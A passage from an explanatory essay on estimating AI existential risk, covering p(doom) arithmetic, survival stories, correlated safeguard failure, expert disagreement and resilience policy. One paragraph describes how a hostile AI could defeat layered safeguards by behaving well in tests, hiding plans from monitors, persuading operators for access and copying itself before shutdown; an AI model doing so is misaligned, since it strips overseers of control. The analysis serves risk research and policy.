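If the paths are independent, the chance that at least one of them ends in disaster is:

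total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

If there are five independent dangers of 10% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 41%. Completely removing one of them lowers this to 34%. That is a large benefit, but the remaining risk is too high to call humanity's future secure.

But the five dangers need not be equally likely. If one has a 30% chance of occurring and the other four have 3% each, the chance of at least one occurring is 38%, and removing the most likely one lowers it to 11%. People who favour a single lever can therefore accept that there are many paths to disaster and still argue that one matters far more than the rest.

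The arithmetic is very different when a disaster requires a chain of events. If it takes five steps and each has an 80% chance of following the last, the disaster has a 33% chance of happening, and blocking any one step prevents it.

Most realistic models combine chains with alternatives. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds up two paths to human extinction or permanent disempowerment:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

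Here *p*₁ is the chance that people build transformative AI, and *p*₂ is the chance that it then takes over. The takeover ends badly if the AI is misaligned, which has probability *p*₃. It also ends badly if the AI is aligned but not corrigible, meaning that it won't let people correct it, and *p*₄ is the chance of this for an aligned AI. Suppose the four values are 80%, 30%, 50% and 20%. The chance of a bad takeover is then about 14%. Perfect alignment would reduce it to about 5%, because an aligned AI might still not be corrigible. Preventing the takeover would reduce it to zero, because both bad outcomes require one. An intervention is therefore most valuable at a step that every path to a bad outcome shares, if there is one.

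Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, looks for weak links in one chain of events, in which a catastrophe follows the first superintelligence within minutes to a couple of weeks. The AI would need to have, or quickly acquire, enough knowledge to cause the catastrophe, turn that knowledge into control of the physical or digital world just as quickly, and then misuse it.

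Luuk tested the chain with simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by trying out hypotheses. In a domain where each physical experiment took 100 time units, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units to finish. In a digital domain, where each test took one unit, it needed 9.4. Rules that made some steps wait for permission also cut the simulated superintelligence's advantage over an ordinary agent in the digital domain, from 8.6 times as fast to 2.8 times.

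Luuk concludes that governments should limit what AI systems can do and which secrets they can learn, rather than how intelligent they are. But in this simulation, greater intelligence only means choosing better hypotheses. An agent can't invent a quicker experiment or learn more from each result, so the simulation's design partly determines the limit on its speed. The six conditions are sufficient for a fast catastrophe, but not every catastrophe requires them all. A slower AI, or a person with dangerous access and no great intelligence, could cause one by other means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that pathway, but researchers must examine the alternatives before claiming to have lowered the overall risk.

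### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, count ways of surviving instead of ways of dying. They start from a simple argument: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one of those claims must be false. They describe four ways this could happen:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
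- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat the four as layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so disaster follows only if the holes line up. They consider the next few thousand years and also count it as a failure if people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives.

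If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing once the previous ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is about 6%. With a 90% chance per layer it is about 66%, and with a 10% chance it is one in 10,000. Two people whose estimates for each layer differ by a factor of nine can therefore differ by a factor of more than 6,000 about the result.

Cappelen and colleagues consider the most optimistic figures inappropriate because every layer faces a serious challenge. Recent progress and investment in AI are evidence against a technical plateau. A ban would require global agreement, but each country has an interest in continuing to develop AI. Alignment could fail because people and AI systems compete for resources, or because the systems resist human control. Oversight has to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, but it still depends on people and equipment that sometimes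 fail.

Under this scheme, optimists must state what they are relying on. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a technical barrier or a ban will stop powerful AI. To estimate the overall risk at 5% or less, that person must also believe that alignment or oversight would save humanity at least 75% of the time if powerful AI were built.

But strengthening one layer could weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is one of the likelier routes to a ban, so a safeguard that prevents small accidents might also prevent the ban that would have stopped a large one. They don't propose causing accidents, only being ready to use one politically. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that a regulator who left safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would be using its victims merely as a means to protect others. The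 accident would also have to be bad enough to bring about a ban, but not so bad that nobody recovered.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list of survival stories is incomplete. For example, several superintelligent systems might exist, and the aligned ones might restrain the others. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper limit on the risk, but they doubt that the limit is much too high. If some unlisted story saved humanity in one in five cases where the four layers failed, the estimated risk would fall from 6% to 5%.

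Dung's example is also relevant to the proposal that one country or company should win the race. If each superintelligence has a 40% chance of being aligned, building only one gives humanity a 40% chance of survival. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, the aligned ones might get about 40% of the resources, which a cautious person would prefer to a 40% chance of everything. But Cappelen and colleagues note that the systems might fight instead, and that the misaligned ones might be more capable or easily destroy humanity despite the aligned ones' efforts.

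### A cause that defeats every safeguard

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the protection from multiple safeguards depends heavily on whether they fail together. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they all fail in exactly the same conditions, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

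One paper compares seven techniques for aligning AI against seven conditions under which they could fail. It tentatively concludes that the techniques share many of these conditions, but far from all. One condition is a high "safety tax", the loss, usually of performance, that comes with making a system safe. A company in a close race might skip several safeguards at once to avoid this loss. Another condition is a sudden jump in AI's abilities, which could take it beyond what several techniques can handle.

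A less reliable safeguard can therefore be worth choosing if it fails in different conditions from the existing one. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but always when the existing one has also failed, reduces the risk of both failing to 5%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, but independently, reduces that risk to 3%.

The same problem affects the safeguards around a single powerful AI, such as tests before its release, a monitor, limits on its access to other computers, and an off switch. If these four are independent and each fails half the time, they all fail 6% of the time. Now add a 10% chance of something that defeats all four:

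0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁴ = 0.156, or about 16%

The table shows how much different improvements would help.

| Change | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.6% |
| Add a fifth safeguard of the same kind | 12.8% |
| Make one safeguard fail 10% of the time instead of 50%, apart from the common cause | 11.1% |
| Make one safeguard perfect, apart from the common cause | 10.0% |
| Remove the common cause | 6.3% |

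On these figures, removing the common cause lowers the total more than three times as much as adding another safeguard, and more than perfecting any one safeguard. This ranking depends on how likely the common cause is. If it had only a 1% chance of occurring, the total would be about 7%. Removing the common cause would make little difference, while perfecting one safeguard would cut the total to 1%.

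A capable and hostile AI is a common cause of failure because it can look for weaknesses in each safeguard and wait until all of them are vulnerable at once. It can behave well during tests, hide its plans from the monitor, persuade an operator to give it more access, and copy itself before anyone tries to switch it off. In an ordinary accident, a failed monitor doesn't make the off switch less likely to work, but an AI that has got past the monitor can probably attack the switch too.

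In the example, each safeguard fails 55% of the time overall, but if three have already failed, the fourth has a 74% chance of failing, because the common cause is by then much more likely to be present. Operators who see three safeguards fail should therefore trust the off switch less than they did before.

People can remove this common cause by not building such an AI, or by making sure it has no wish to defeat the safeguards. A measure that did either would be far more valuable than one more layer of protection. But it would have to work for every powerful AI that anyone builds, and people would have to know that it had worked. It would also do little about the other common causes that Dung and Mai describe, such as companies skipping their safeguards to save money.

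### What the survival stories leave out

Vredenburgh also objects that the scheme assumes an abrupt catastrophe. She uses Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk to argue that a technical plateau might not end the danger, because AI that never became extremely powerful could still spread through banks, armies and governments until an ordinary shock made them collapse together. She also thinks a future in which people survive with very little wellbeing should count as an existential catastrophe.

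Her example is the financial system. Banks gradually reduced their cash reserves, and for years nothing went badly wrong because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. These small shortfalls gave nobody a reason to tighten the rules. When danger accumulates like this, an accident may be a poor trigger for a ban, since accidents can remain manageable until just before the collapse. She suggests testing social systems the way central banks now test commercial banks, by working out how they would cope with a sudden shock.

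Cappelen and colleagues reply that their scheme covers thousands of years. If fairly weak AI caused human extinction over centuries, it was powerful enough to do so, and by their definition there was no technical plateau. This keeps the scheme consistent but changes what its users have to estimate. A person who gives a plateau a 50% chance may have been thinking only about whether superintelligence is possible. If weaker AI would ruin a quarter of the futures without superintelligence, the plateau layer's chance of success falls to 37.5%, and the overall risk rises from about 6% to about 8% even if the other layers stay the same.

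Vredenburgh also doubts that governments would stop accumulative risk by applying the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should avoid choices with a large enough chance of very serious harm. A government that refuses any AI release with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe would still accept a thousand releases with a one in 10,000 chance each, which together would carry a risk of about 10%. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem. They argue that a government applying the principle properly would also consider how each release makes later ones more likely and harder to reverse.

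### What surveys and arguments show

In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of researchers who work on AI safety and governance. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included a takeover by a superintelligence, a gradual loss of control, war and deliberate misuse. The researchers disagreed considerably about which were most likely, and many had little confidence in their own answers. This disagreement makes it harder to choose where to intervene.

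That survey predates ChatGPT, so it is mainly of historical interest. Its results also fit two quite different patterns of expert opinion. Five dangers would each average 20% if every expert divided their estimate evenly among them, or if a fifth of the experts were certain of each one. In the second case, there might be only one real danger, with experts disagreeing about which it is, and research that settled the question could make a single intervention very valuable.

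Most later surveys ask about the overall probability of disaster, and estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, cites LeCun as saying that his estimate is below 1%. Irving's estimate for smarter-than-human AI is about 50%. An overall figure doesn't show which dangers an expert has in mind, so it is little help in choosing between interventions.

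*Why They Disagree*, a December 2025 study revised in September 2026, looks at people's reasons instead. Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong used several language models to extract arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. The models classified each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. Two people checked the results for 30 speakers.

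The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. When the researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, 82% of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs. The disagreements over existential risk came mostly from forecasts and causal claims, and much less from values or present facts.

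LeCun and Yampolskiy are the study's main example. Both think human extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how quickly its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as they go along, such as personal AI assistants that block attempts at persuasion the way spam filters block junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. Yampolskiy thinks there will be no second chance. In Bostrom's terms, they disagree partly about whether humanity faces a lethal step or a long series of correctable problems.

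Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the language models had to infer at least one unstated premise in 76% of the arguments. The count of contradictory pairs also gives more weight to guests who drew many conclusions. But evidence could help settle disputes about forecasts and causes, at least for people who haven't made up their minds.

### Policies for several dangers at once

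When the dangers are separate, a measure that partly reduces all of them can be better than one that completely removes a single danger. In the earlier example of five 10% dangers, removing one leaves a total risk of 34%, while cutting each by a third leaves 29%. Backup power, spare hospital capacity and people who can run essential services without AI would help after many kinds of accident or attack.

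Jackson (2026) argues for such resilience in a RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected. Jackson expects such accidents with AI too, particularly when agents act quickly inside already complicated systems. He cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

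His four scenarios range from occasional small accidents, whose costs are far below the benefits of AI, to a "firestorm" of damage that stops short of human extinction. He argues that resilience would be valuable in all of them and could even help a country that had lost the race to advanced AI. Suppose the winner gets benefits of $100 billion a year and suffers $95 billion of damage, for a net gain of $5 billion. A rival that starts five years later but suffers 5% less damage gains $9.75 billion a year, and its total gain overtakes the winner's in the eleventh year.

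This gives governments a selfish reason to prepare, which is useful because appeals to humanity's common interest have not produced a binding agreement. But the argument depends on society surviving each accident and learning from it. Resilience to power cuts and data leaks might not help against a superintelligence trying to prevent recovery.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to rivalry between states. They think an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it could "ride out" a period in which a rival was ahead. Their model is the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry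 became more stable partly because missile submarines could survive a surprise attack, so a government did not have to fire first for fear of losing its weapons.

The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible. That makes sense if nobody knows which danger will come first. However, Frelinger and Mueller don't propose slowing AI down, so their strategy does little about a misaligned superintelligence that a country builds itself. It could even make one harder to stop. If a dangerous system were running in data centres built to withstand foreign attack, a rival would find it harder to sabotage them. Backup power that keeps the data centres running during a crisis could also keep the system running, unless the operators can still switch it off.
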